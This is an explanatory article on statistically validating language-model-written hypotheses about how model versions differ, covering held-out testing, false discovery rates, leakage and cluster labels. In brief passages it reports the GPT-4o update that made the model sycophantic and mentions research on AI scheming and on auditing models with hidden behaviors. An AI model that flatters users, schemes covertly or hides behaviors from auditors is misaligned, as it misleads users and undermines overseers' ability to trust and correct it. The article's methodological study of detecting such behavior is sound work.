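# Statistical Validation of Language-Generated Hypotheses about Model Behavior

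## How language models describe behavior, and how a description can be false

Language models now read the outputs of other language models and describe, in ordinary sentences, what those outputs have in common or how two sets of them differ. Developers use these descriptions to learn what changed between two versions of a model, researchers use them to look for side effects of further training, and companies use them to find out what people ask their assistants for. A description such as "model B hedges more than model A" is a hypothesis, because the pattern it states may not exist. Statistical validation means testing each hypothesis against outputs and reporting only those that the evidence supports, with some control over how many of them are false.

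This approach is appealing because nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used it to compare two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used more tables, an undocumented change. A direct count confirmed this, with table markup in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

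A language model asked how two models differ will usually describe a difference, whether or not one exists. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) compared a model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the paper's system wrote 135 hypotheses about how the two differed, one for each topic, and none passed the statistical test. A few may have described real differences too small to detect, but a reader could not have identified them from the hypotheses alone.

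### The procedure on one example

Usually, one model proposes hypotheses and something else checks them. This procedure goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3 to propose how two collections of text differed. GPT-3 could read only five texts from each collection at a time, so its proposals rested on very little evidence, and some amounted to a "rant" about a single text. A second model therefore checked every proposal on 400 random pairs of texts and ranked the proposals by how often they held. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) split each collection in half, so that the system drew its proposals from one half and evaluators checked them on the other. The check was necessary because many proposals were at least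 as often true of the other collection as of the one they described.

An invented example, close to the set-up of Kempf and colleagues, shows the whole sequence. A company has two versions of an assistant, A and the newer B, and wants to know how B behaves differently from A. These two versions are the target models.

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts. With different prompts, a difference between the answers might only reflect a difference between the questions.
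2. The company splits the prompts at random into two halves. The 500 pairs of answers to one half form the discovery set, and the other 500 pairs form the held-out set.
3. A language model, the describer, reads the discovery set in batches of 20 pairs and writes eight hypotheses for each batch. Twenty-five batches give 200 hypotheses.
4. A verifier takes one hypothesis and one held-out pair and decides which of the two answers fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. The verifier can be a program or a person; here it is a second language model. It receives the answers in random order, without the names of the versions that wrote them.
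5. The company counts the verdicts, 500 for each hypothesis and 100,000 in all, runs a statistical test on each set of 500, and reports the hypotheses that pass.

Cluster labels are produced in a similar way. Suppose the company asks what kinds of answer B gives, without comparing B to A. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, and groups neighbors into clusters. The describer then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title, perhaps "urges the user to see a professional". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this design that Anthropic uses to study how people use its assistant Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, reports that the model that writes Clio's titles also receives contrasting items from other clusters.

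A cluster's title implies that the description fits outputs inside the cluster more often than outputs outside it. The 2022 paper by Zhong and colleagues therefore treated cluster labeling as another comparison of two collections, the cluster and everything else. The verifier can check the title on outputs from inside and outside the cluster that the describer never read.

### A striking example and a pattern

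A describer can find a quotation to support almost any hypothesis. Suppose one of version B's 500 discovery answers tells a user that her doctor is probably hiding something. The company will want to know about that answer, which establishes without statistics that B can write such things. But one answer can't establish that B tends to write them, or does so more than A. A may have written something equally bad in reply to another prompt, in an answer that the describer passed over.

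*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between "failure cases" and "failure modes". A failure case is a single instance, while a failure mode is a predictive relationship between inputs and outputs. One case is enough for someone trying to break a model's safeguards, but a failure mode is more useful to a developer because it indicates where the next failures will occur. A claim about a tendency is a claim about rates, and one quoted answer gives almost no information about a rate, especially when the describer picked it out of hundreds because it was striking.

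Research on AI "scheming", in which models are suspected of covertly pursuing their own aims, has drawn the same complaint. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares it to earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes and design studies with proper controls. In the running example, version A is the control, and the 500 held-out pairs provide rates rather than anecdotes.

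### What the test measures

For example, for the hypothesis "B hedges more than A", the verifier picks B's answer as more hedged in 190 of the 500 held-out pairs, picks A's in 140, and finds no difference in 170.

The null hypothesis is that the pattern is absent. Here, that means the verifier is as likely to pick A as B when it detects a difference, so the 330 decided pairs would behave like 330 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 190 or more heads in 330 tosses, it is about 0.0035, so chance alone would seldom produce such a lead.

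The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.0035 therefore does not mean there is a 0.35% chance that the hypothesis is false, though people often read it that way.

Suppose the company reports every hypothesis with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and that 40 of the 200 hypotheses describe real differences and 160 do not, though nobody would know this in practice. About 5% of the 160, or eight, will pass anyway. Each of these is a false discovery, a hypothesis reported as validated although its null hypothesis is true. If the tests have 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a pattern that is present, then 32 of the 40 real differences will also pass. The company will report 40 findings, of which eight, or a fifth, are false.

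The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of that fraction:

FDR = expected value of (false discoveries ÷ all reported discoveries),

where the fraction counts as zero if the company reports nothing. In the example it is roughly 20%, four times the threshold of 5%, because the two percentages have different denominators: the threshold applies to the 160 hypotheses with nothing behind them, the FDR to the 40 on the list. Without any test it can be far worse. Madras and colleagues measured rates of about 0.4 to 0.95 for agents that reported whatever they judged to be a pattern.

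A stricter threshold lowers both the FDR and the test's power. At 0.01, the company could expect one or two false discoveries, but power would fall from 80% to about 56%, so the test would miss 17 or 18 of the 40 real differences, up from eight.

### Five ways a reported hypothesis can mislead

The arithmetic above assumes that the company ran the procedure properly and that the verifier was always right, but real reports go wrong in other ways too.

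1. The hypothesis fits chance features of the sample. Suppose A and B both apologize in 10% of their answers, independently of each other. In a batch of 20 pairs there is still a 9% chance that B apologizes at least three times more often than A, and a describer that reads the batch may well write "B apologizes more". It has described those 20 pairs correctly and the two models wrongly.

2. The verifier errs. If it mistakes length for caution, and B writes longer answers, then "B hedges more" will pass with a tiny p-value, and further prompts will only make the p-value smaller. A low rate of error is enough to invent a rare behavior. In *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors, a check for one training fault still flagged 0.6% of the worst-affected model's responses after the repair, and on inspection those flags proved to be false positives.

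3. The hypothesis is the lucky one among many. If A and B were the same model under two names, about ten of the 200 hypotheses would still reach a p-value of 0.05 on the held-out set. One of them might be "B uses more sporting metaphors". Presented alone, without the other 199, it looks like solid evidence.

4. The finding repeats another finding. "B hedges more", "B says 'perhaps' more often" and "B avoids firm conclusions" may all rest on the same 60 answers, so that a reader counts three changes where there was one. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues did this with airline reviews: it returned two findings about rude staff, one adding that they were unprofessional and the other that they were unhelpful.

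5. The hypothesis is true but negligible. Say B closes 99% of its answers with an offer of further help and A closes 96% of them that way. On 500 prompts the gap passes a test comfortably, and hardly anyone needs to act on it. The American Statistical Association made the general point in its 2016 statement on p-values, which the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* recounts: statistical significance is not the same as practical importance.

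These failures need different remedies. Testing on held-out outputs catches a hypothesis that fits only the discovery set, but not a verifier that labels long outputs as cautious, because it will make the same mistake on those outputs too. Correcting for the number of tests will not remove the difference in offers of further help, because that difference is real.

### What is at stake in an audit

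An auditor who examines a model before release can miss a behavior or report one that isn't there. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of methods for making models disclose their hidden behaviors, treats the second error as worse, because a method that returns nothing is merely unhelpful, while one that confidently names a wrong behavior misleads the audit. Suppose a chance result convinces the company that B flatters its users more than A does. The company retrains B to flatter less, perhaps making it curt, then repeats the test on fresh prompts and finds no difference. It will record a successful repair, even though B never flattered users more than A did.

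The ranking holds only if people don't mistake a method's failure to find a problem for evidence that there is none. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how it had launched an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree with users. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's offline evaluations and A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, generally looked good. Willison (2025), commenting on the account, wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting the automated results overrule the testers' impressions.

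That is a fair criticism, but it does not make impressions better evidence than measurements. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The testers had a vague hypothesis, and the good results came from tests of other things. To test the hypothesis, somebody would have had to turn "slightly off" into a statement that a verifier could check by comparing each answer with the previous version's.

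## Turning a sentence into a testable claim

"B is more cautious than A" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which kind of prompt it covers, or whether an answer counts as cautious when it contains a single warning or only when B's answer contains more warnings than A's. Whoever sets up the test has to decide both, and each choice changes the claim being tested.

*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should decide what they want to claim before they choose a statistical method. It compares two question-answering systems that correctly answered 72.4% and 68.9% of 2,376 questions. If the systems were equally accurate, a lead at least this large would have a probability of 0.0037, so there is good evidence that the first system is better. But a researcher might want to claim that it is better by at least one percentage point.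 The same data did not support that stronger claim under the paper's decision rule, because the most credible values for the true lead ran from 0.9 to 6.1 points, a range that includes values below one point.

A mismatch of this kind is especially likely with machine-written hypotheses, since the describer writes the sentence and somebody else writes the test.

### What to settle before the test

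A hypothesis can hold on one population of prompts and fail on another. Pope and colleagues' hypotheses about the Harry Potter model all failed on prompts about personality, but about ten of 50 passed when that model and its original completed sentences from Wikipedia. Those that passed described a model that left blanks, gave vague answers and assigned people the wrong roles. A population can also give a behavior no chance to appear. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they compared detected this assumption on prompts from real users, few of which could reveal it.

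The unit is whatever receives one verdict, which can be an output, a pair of outputs or a whole conversation. Testing "B gives way when the user insists" requires a conversation, because a single answer can't show B giving way. The choice of unit also determines how much evidence there is. Fifty prompts answered ten times each yield 500 outputs, but B may give the same warning in all ten answers to a question about chest pain. A test that treats those ten answers as independent will produce a p-value that is too small.

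The direction of a claim determines its null hypothesis. If the claim is that B is "more cautious" than A, the null hypothesis is that B is no more cautious than A, and only a lead for B counts against it. In the earlier hedging example, 190 verdicts for B and 140 for A gave a p-value of 0.0035. If the company had only wanted to know whether the two versions differed, an equal lead for A would also have counted as evidence, and the p-value would have been 0.007. The direction has to come from the discovery set. Someone who chooses it by checking which version is ahead on the held-out set, and then reports the one-sided p-value, reports half the correct figure.

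Finally, the verifier needs a rule for deciding each case. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits such as a liking for owls pass from one generation of models to the next, used a keyword search to detect the trait. A person who did not know which model had written each answer agreed with the search on all 340 audited answers. Seven language models rated the same answers, and only six answers drew disagreement, all on the boundary between naming an owl and expressing a preference for it. The rule must therefore specify whether "an owl is a bird of prey" counts.

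### Four forms of test

**A yes/no property of one output.** The 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues defines T(h, x) as the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h is true of text x. "Mentions family" is true of a text about the writer's daughter and false of one about going to school. The paper estimated T by averaging the answers of three crowdworkers. In the notation of the running example, the quantity to test is

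V(h) = average of T(h, x) over B's outputs − average of T(h, x) over A's outputs,

and the null hypothesis is that V is zero or less. A pass establishes that B's outputs have the property more often than A's on these prompts. It can miss a difference of degree: if both versions put a warning in every answer, V is zero, even if B gives five warnings to A's one. Nor does a pass make the finding useful. The paper's example is a comparison of high-scoring with low-scoring essays, where "achieves higher scores" has a V of 1 and tells the reader nothing about how the essays differ in style.

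**A pairwise comparison.** The 2022 paper by Zhong and colleagues treats a hypothesis as a function of two texts. For a description s, such as "cautious",

h(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise.

The paper settles what "people consider" by a majority vote of crowdworkers. If D₁ is the collection that the hypothesis describes and D₀ is the other one, the classification accuracy is

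CA(h) = expected value of h(x₁, x₀), with x₁ drawn at random from D₁ and x₀ from D₀.

CA is how often the description picks out the right text from a random pair. The paper also used CA to score cluster labels. Over ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, the system's labels averaged 0.80 and an expert's averaged 0.77.

Crowdworkers are expensive, so the paper replaced them with a model that judges each pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time:

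estimate of h = ½ × [V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1].

Here V is the model's verdict on whether the first text is more s than the second, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (It is unrelated to the V in the 2023 paper.) Yes followed by no gives a score of 1, no followed by yes gives 0, and the same verdict in both orders gives 0.5. A model that always answers yes therefore scores 0.5, the chance level.

Kempf and colleagues instead paired answers to the same prompt, as in the running example, and let the verifier choose "neither". They reported two numbers: frequency, the share of pairs in which the verifier sees a difference, and accuracy, the share of those in which it points to the model that the hypothesis names. If each "neither" counts as a half, then

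CA = ½ + frequency × (accuracy − ½).

For the hedging example, frequency is 330/500 = 0.66, accuracy is 190/330 = 0.576, and CA is 0.55. Separating frequency from accuracy matters most when a behavior is rare. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, which gives a CA of only 0.517. That CA looks like noise, even though all of the about 17 verdicts supported the hypothesis.

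A pass in a pairwise comparison shows that when the verifier detects a difference, it picks B more often than chance would explain. Both versions could still be reckless, so a pass doesn't show that B is cautious.

The verifier in Pope and colleagues' system receives a hypothesis about two models, then a single held-out prompt and answer, with no label showing which model wrote the answer. It scores how well the text matches the first model rather than the second, from 0 to 100. These scores give an AUC, the probability that a random output of the first model scores higher than a random output of the second, where 0.5 is chance. A Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together, gives the p-value. Passing shows that the hypothesis helps the verifier tell the models apart, which is weaker than showing that it is true.

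A testable claim can compare the rate of a behavior with a threshold. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that summarizes famous novels, with the null hypothesis that at most 20% of its summaries run to more than 100 words. Suppose 28 of 100 summaries do. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of 28 or more would be about 0.034, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level in favor of a rate above 20%. This kind of claim involves only one model, which suits an auditor who has no earlier version to compare. The result depends on the threshold. Against 25%, the same 28 summaries would give a p-value of about 0.28, so the auditor has to choose the threshold before counting.

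### One sentence, four answers

Suppose the company tests "B is more cautious" in all four forms on its 500 held-out prompts. The figures are invented.

| Form | What the sentence becomes | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no property | B tells the user to consult a professional more often than A does | B: 45 of 500; A: 60 of 500 | Fails |
| Pairwise comparison | Of two answers to one prompt, B's is the more cautious | B: 210; A: 150; neither: 140 (p ≈ 0.001) | Passes |
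| Blinded guess | "B is more cautious" helps to identify the author of a single answer | AUC 0.53 on 250 answers from each version (p ≈ 0.12) | Fails |
| Threshold | More than 20% of B's answers contain a warning | 130 of 500, or 26% (p < 0.001) | Passes |

All four results can come from the same two models. Suppose B softens its wording, writing "this may help" where A writes "this will help", but refers fewer people to a professional. The softer wording is visible when the two answers are side by side, so the pairwise comparison passes. It is much harder to see in a single answer, because a careful reply about chest pain might come from a careful model or just from the topic of the prompt. If 27% of A's answers also contain a warning, passing the threshold is no evidence of a change.

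Which of the four tests of caution to use depends on what the company is worried about. If it worries that users will skip the doctor, it should look at the yes/no result, which contradicts the headline finding that B is more cautious. If it reports only that "B is more cautious (p = 0.001)", a reader may well conclude that B is safer for patients.

### Sentences that are only partly true

Suppose the describer writes that B's answers are "shorter, vaguer and more apologetic", when they are much shorter but no vaguer or more apologetic. A blinded verifier can identify B most of the time from length alone, so the hypothesis can pass even though two of its three claims are false. The model trained on risky financial advice averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, compared with 496 for the original. For that pair, almost any hypothesis containing the word "shorter" would probably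 pass, even if the rest of it were false.

Pope and colleagues describe a validated hypothesis as a supported indicator of a difference, and warn that some of its clauses may be inaccurate. In their test with planted personas, some hypotheses passed without naming the persona. They also point out that selecting hypotheses for how well they identify a model rewards long ones, because every extra cue can help. According to one of their validated hypotheses, the original model digresses, makes sweeping or contradictory claims and sometimes endorses problematic statements, while the altered model reasons step by step, states its ethical limits and stresses transparency. A language model sorts such results into separate themes to make them readable, but the system does not test the themes, so they have no p-values.

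In a yes/no test, the same compound sentence can fail for the opposite reason, because an answer counts only if it is short, vague and apologetic. If only 2% of B's answers meet all three conditions, the test may detect no difference even though B is more apologetic overall.

It is better to split the sentence into three hypotheses and test each one. In the 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues, GPT-3 tended to write completions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which contain two claims, the second about a whole group rather than a single text. As a crude fix, the system banned words like "group" and cut off the completion at the first comma or period. Today, a describer can be told to write one claim per sentence. Splitting increases the number of tests, and so the correction for multiple testing, but this is worthwhile because it shows which of the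 three claims is true. If the company cares about answers that are short, vague and apologetic together, it can test that combination as a fourth hypothesis.

### Wording that a verifier can apply

Splitting doesn't help with a word like "cautious", which readers interpret differently. Zhong and colleagues (2022) observe that natural language has no canonical interpretation, and cite research in which annotators from different social backgrounds disagreed about whether a sentence was offensive. A verifier will still return a verdict on every pair, but its interpretation of the word may differ from that of the person who later reads the report.

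The solution is to put the rule into the hypothesis. Madras and colleagues instructed their describers to specify in detail how to test each hypothesis, and filtered out hypotheses that lacked this detail. They suspect that hypotheses without a valid, checkable meaning may explain why some methods exceeded the target false discovery rate on some tasks. In the running example, the company could write "When a user describes a symptom, B recommends seeing a doctor more often than A does," and two people would mostly agree on how to apply it.

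The drawback of making a sentence testable is that it narrows the claim. Kempf and colleagues warn against hypotheses that are too specific to generalize, such as "uses '|' more often", and those too abstract to act on, such as "produces better responses". A sensible compromise is to test several narrow hypotheses about caution and report each result in the wording of its hypothesis. If referrals fall while qualifiers rise, the report should give both results and leave out the word "cautious".

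### When a program should decide

A program is a better verifier than a language model for properties visible in the characters of the text, such as hyperlinks, word counts, tables, equations and exact phrases. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues found that spam messages contained more hyperlinks than other messages, but its verifier could not detect hyperlinks as reliably as a simple rule could. A program applies the same rule to every output, takes little compute, and does not rate an output as more cautious because it is longer.

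Programs can also check a model's verdicts. Kempf and colleagues used them to count equations and tables in answers from the two Gemini releases. The share of answers with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The share with tables rose by about 13 percentage points, close to the 11.4% of held-out pairs in which the model acting as verifier reported a difference. However, tables are about as easy to judge as any property.

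A program that measures hedging by searching for "perhaps" will miss "I could be wrong about this" and will count a "perhaps" spoken by a character in a story. A company that uses such a program should report only that B uses "perhaps" more often. Before claiming that B hedges more, the company needs to have people read a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced them, and then compare their judgments with the program's counts, as the owl study did.

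## Testing on outputs the describer has not seen

A describer will find something that separates 50 answers by A from 50 answers by B, even if the two versions behave identically. Suppose the answers are paired, one from each version, and compared on 200 features, such as apologies, exclamation marks or sporting metaphors. Suppose also that none of the features differs between the versions, that they vary independently, and that one answer in each pair always shows more of the feature than the other. For a typical feature, B's answer will show more of it in 25 of the 50 pairs, give or take three or four. For the feature with the highest count, B's answer will show more in 34 or 35 pairs, or about 69%. At 35 pairs, a test on the same 50 gives a p-value of about 0.003. On 50 new pairs, B's answer will show more of that feature about half the time.

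The p-value is wrong because its calculation assumes that somebody chose the feature before looking at the pairs. A statistician with a list of all 200 features could correct for the search, but a describer leaves no such list. It may write eight hypotheses about a batch, and nobody knows how many other patterns it would have reported if they had turned up. Testing on held-out outputs avoids this problem because a chance pattern in the discovery set has no tendency to recur in outputs the describer has not seen, however widely it searched.

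Egami, Fong and colleagues made this argument for social scientists in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (preprint 2018, published 2022). Social scientists often read the texts from an experiment, invent categories for them, and then measure the experiment's effect on the same texts. In the preprint, Egami, Fong and colleagues add that people are good at justifying a category after the fact, so a plausible explanation is little protection against a chance pattern.

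It also describes a less obvious problem, which is that a researcher's categories can depend on who gets the treatment. In a hypothetical experiment on four people, two will write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two will write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. If the first two are treated, the researcher reads only about morals and immigration, and sets up two categories. If one person from each pair is treated, all four subjects appear and the researcher sets up four. Because the categories change with the assignment, the experiment has no fixed effect to estimate. Describers have the same problem, since a different batch of answers would have led to different hypotheses. Once the company fixes the wording and turns to new outputs, it has a definite claim to test.

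Reusing the discovery set sometimes introduces only a small bias. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) used 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read half of the abstracts, with their group labels, and proposed five themes that separated the groups, such as an emphasis on causal inference. The model then scored all the abstracts on these themes. The gaps between the groups tended to be only slightly larger in the half it had read. But these groups really did differ, whereas in the example of the 200 features the entire 19-point lead was spurious. Without held-out data, a researcher can't tell which situation applies.

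### How to split

For the company with versions A and B, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect prompts that represent the population the claims will cover, and put near-copies of the same prompt into one group.
2. Assign whole groups at random to the discovery set or the held-out set. Egami and colleagues recommend an even split by default. They also suggest balancing the halves on characteristics of interest, which here might mean an equal share of medical questions in each.
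3. Put the held-out set out of reach. Nobody should use it to adjust the describer's instructions, or even for preliminary steps such as cleaning the text.
4. Run the describer on the discovery set as often as necessary. People can delete, reword or add hypotheses at this stage, and can try out the verifier's rules on discovery answers.
5. Write down the final hypotheses, the rule for each verdict, the statistical test and the correction for multiple testing.
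6. Open the held-out set, run every test on the list once, and report the failures along with the passes.

The last step is the hardest to follow. Egami and colleagues ran a survey experiment on how Americans would punish a man who had entered the country illegally. They sorted the free-text answers into topics using half of the data, labeled the topics, and then applied them to the other half. They realized only then that some labels were inaccurate. They had tried to fit the topics into three categories (prison, deportation and permission to stay), but the answers suggested others. Relabeling the topics after seeing the second half would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 respondents and ran the experiment again. Two team members then labeled the topics independently and agreed on a final set before opening the new second half.

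A company that generates its own data can recover from such a mistake more easily, by writing new prompts. It should not reword the failed hypothesis and test it again on the same held-out answers, because the new wording would depend on those answers.

Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a third party keep the held-out data until the researcher has committed to a list of hypotheses. They prefer this to registering the whole analysis in advance because a language model may give different output when rerun, and because people need the freedom to discard useless hypotheses. An auditor could do the same. The archived list would show that nobody had adjusted the hypotheses to fit the result, even if the describer never produced the same list again.

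### Leakage between prompts

Splitting outputs at random is not enough when the company has several answers to each prompt. Suppose B answers a question about chest pain ten times and mentions aspirin in nine of the answers. If five answers land on each side of the split, the describer may write "B recommends aspirin more often", and the held-out set will seem to confirm it, even though all the evidence comes from one question. Pope and colleagues therefore split by prompt, so that all answers to a prompt fall on the same side.

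Near-copies of a prompt cause the same leak. "My chest hurts, what should I do?" and "What should I do about chest pain?" will get similar answers, and so will 50 prompts made by changing the name in a template. The first step of the procedure therefore groups near-copies together.

The more general the claim, the more the held-out prompts should differ from the prompts used to generate the hypothesis. Pope and colleagues sorted prompts into clusters by subject, drew each hypothesis from one cluster, and tested it on unseen prompts from the same cluster. They also measured how well each validated hypothesis worked on the other clusters. For a model in which they had edited ten facts, hypotheses from sentence-completion prompts had an average AUC of 0.71 within their own cluster and 0.61 elsewhere, so they carried over to other subjects but were much weaker there. If the company tests a hypothesis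 only on medical prompts, it should limit its claim to medical prompts.

### Ten answers are not ten prompts

Putting all the answers to a prompt on one side prevents leakage, but it doesn't make those answers independent of one another. The within-prompt correlation, written ρ, measures how far they are from independence. It is 0 if two verdicts on the same prompt are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. For n prompts with m answers each,

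effective number of outputs = n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. With 500 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 5,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,350 independent ones. Sampling more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 500 ÷ 0.3, or about 1,670, independent outputs. One answer to each of 5,000 different prompts would provide the full 5,000.

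A test that ignores the correlation underestimates the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a result, here by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. A lead that seems to be 2.5 standard errors above zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006, is only about 1.3 above, with a p-value of about 0.10.

The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts for each prompt and run the test on the 500 averages. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten answers to each drawn prompt, recalculates the difference between A and B, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written Russian text, used this method on 45 writing tasks with many texts each. It resampled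 whole tasks because a new set of tasks might have given different results.

### An early system and its two halves

Splitting the data is useful only if the final test uses only held-out data. An early system, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, ran two checks, one on each half of the data. They applied it to 675 problems, each comparing two collections of text, with about 17,000 texts per collection.

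For each problem, GPT-3 read small samples from the discovery half and proposed 60 hypotheses about how the first collection differed from the second. A smaller language model, Flan-T5, then judged whether each hypothesis was true of individual texts. The system discarded every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001 and repeated the process for the second collection. This screen also used the discovery half and left 3,296 "discoveries".

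The researchers paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to check 21 discoveries on the held-out half, because checking all of them would have cost too much. They chose the 21 by hand, partly because they expected them to pass with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen passed after a correction that aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%. Because the 21 were not a random sample, their pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,275 were true.

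The paper's main text gives details of five of the 13. The figures below are the estimated differences between the two collections in how often each description is true.

| Description | Flan-T5, discovery half | Crowdworkers, held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches argue for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trump's speeches call illegal immigrants criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 |
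| Texts that one of two classifiers gets wrong have an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline mention a lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Every difference shrank, and four of the five fell by half or more. Reusing the discovery half may explain some of this, but probably not most of it. GPT-3 received only a few texts at a time and only a small part of a typical collection overall, so most of the texts in the screen were new to it. The change from Flan-T5 to crowdworkers is a more likely cause, but the comparison can't separate the two effects because both things changed at once.

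The screen was still useful for choosing hypotheses. In a test on artificial collections with known differences, GPT-4 proposed the hypotheses, and the system found the right answer in 27% of problems when it reported the one with the best screening score, compared with 8% when it picked one at random. A company can use its discovery set in the same way to choose hypotheses for its final list, but it should not report the p-values from that screen. For the description of Obama's speeches, the screen's p-value was about 10⁻⁷³, while the crowdworkers' was about 0.0001.

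### Is there any difference at all?

Before testing 200 statements about how B differs from A, the company can test whether B differs from A at all. If two groups of texts differ, a good enough reader should be able to guess which group a new text belongs to. Modarressi and colleagues gave Gemini the 100 abstracts in the discovery half with their group labels, then had it assign the other 100, without labels, to the groups. Gemini assigned 86% correctly, compared with the 71% it would have gotten by always guessing the larger group.

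To find out whether chance could explain the improvement, they shuffled the true labels of the held-out abstracts and scored the same guesses against the shuffled labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles in which the guesses do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

None of 10,000 shuffles did better, which puts the p-value at about 0.0001. This calculation assumes nothing about how the model guesses, only that the model had no access to the held-out labels, including during training. That is why the team invented its own grouping instead of using a published one.

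In the running example, a language model could study the 500 labeled discovery pairs and then guess which answer in each held-out pair came from B. If the two versions were identical, the model would guess right about 250 times in 500. If it guessed right 280 times, the p-value would be about 0.004. Because the answers come in pairs, a permutation test must swap labels within each pair, not shuffle them across the whole set.

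A positive result on the general test doesn't support any particular hypothesis, and the test can miss a rare behavior. Kempf and colleagues' hypothesis about harmful financial advice applied to only 3.4% of pairs. If a model recognized every such pair and guessed at the rest, a test on 500 pairs would detect the difference less than one time in five. Still, if the test finds nothing while the list contains 20 confident claims of large, common differences, the company should doubt the list.

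*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test of whether the answers to a single prompt differ between two conditions, such as two versions of a model. The test samples many answers under each condition and converts them into embeddings. It then compares how similar the answers are within the first condition with how similar they are across the two. To obtain a p-value, it shuffles the answers between the conditions and repeats the comparison. Repeated samples are independent evidence here because the claim concerns only that one prompt, but they would not support a claim about prompts in general.

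This test can detect only differences that the embeddings capture. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as the same answer. That suits someone who cares about medical content, but someone looking for changes in style might miss them.

The guessing method can also show how much a list of findings leaves out. A member of Modarressi and colleagues' team scored the held-out abstracts on the five themes, and a simple statistical model used only those scores to guess the groups, correctly for 85% of the abstracts. The themes therefore captured (85 − 71) ÷ (86 − 71), or 93%, of the improvement that Gemini achieved with the full text. This figure is rough because, with only 100 abstracts, each correct guess moves it by almost seven points. A low figure would still be a useful warning that the describer had missed something important.

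### Cluster labels

Clusters need separate treatment because the algorithm that forms them has already grouped the data by their differences. Suppose 100 random numbers are drawn from a single bell curve and split into the higher 50 and the lower 50. The averages of the two groups will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution. If the groups had been fixed in advance, a gap that large would be overwhelming evidence of a difference between them.

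In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 observations of two features, and used a standard algorithm to sort each dataset into three clusters. A conventional test far too often rejected the hypothesis that two of the clusters had the same average.

Splitting the sample did not remove the false positives that arise when the same data are used to form clusters and to test for differences between them. In one experiment, clusters were formed from one half of the data, each observation in the other half was assigned to the cluster of its nearest neighbors, and the test was run on the second half only. The false positives remained because the assignment used the same features as the test. If a program puts new answers into a "long" cluster because they are long, they will be longer than the rest. *Selective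 inference for k-means clustering* (2022) reports the same problem for another common clustering algorithm. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) explains why ordinary tests of one feature at a time are also invalid after clustering.

These papers correct the p-value by comparing the observed gap only with gaps from datasets that would have produced the same clusters. The correction works for averages of numerical features, but it doesn't directly apply to a title such as "urges the user to see a professional", whose truth depends on a verifier's reading of each answer.

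New outputs can still show whether a title describes its cluster. The company first fixes the clusters and the rule for assigning answers to them. It then collects new answers and has the program assign them. The verifier receives the title and one answer at a time, without the cluster assignments, and decides whether the title fits. Two numbers summarize the result:

precision = answers in the cluster that fit the title ÷ all answers that fit the title,

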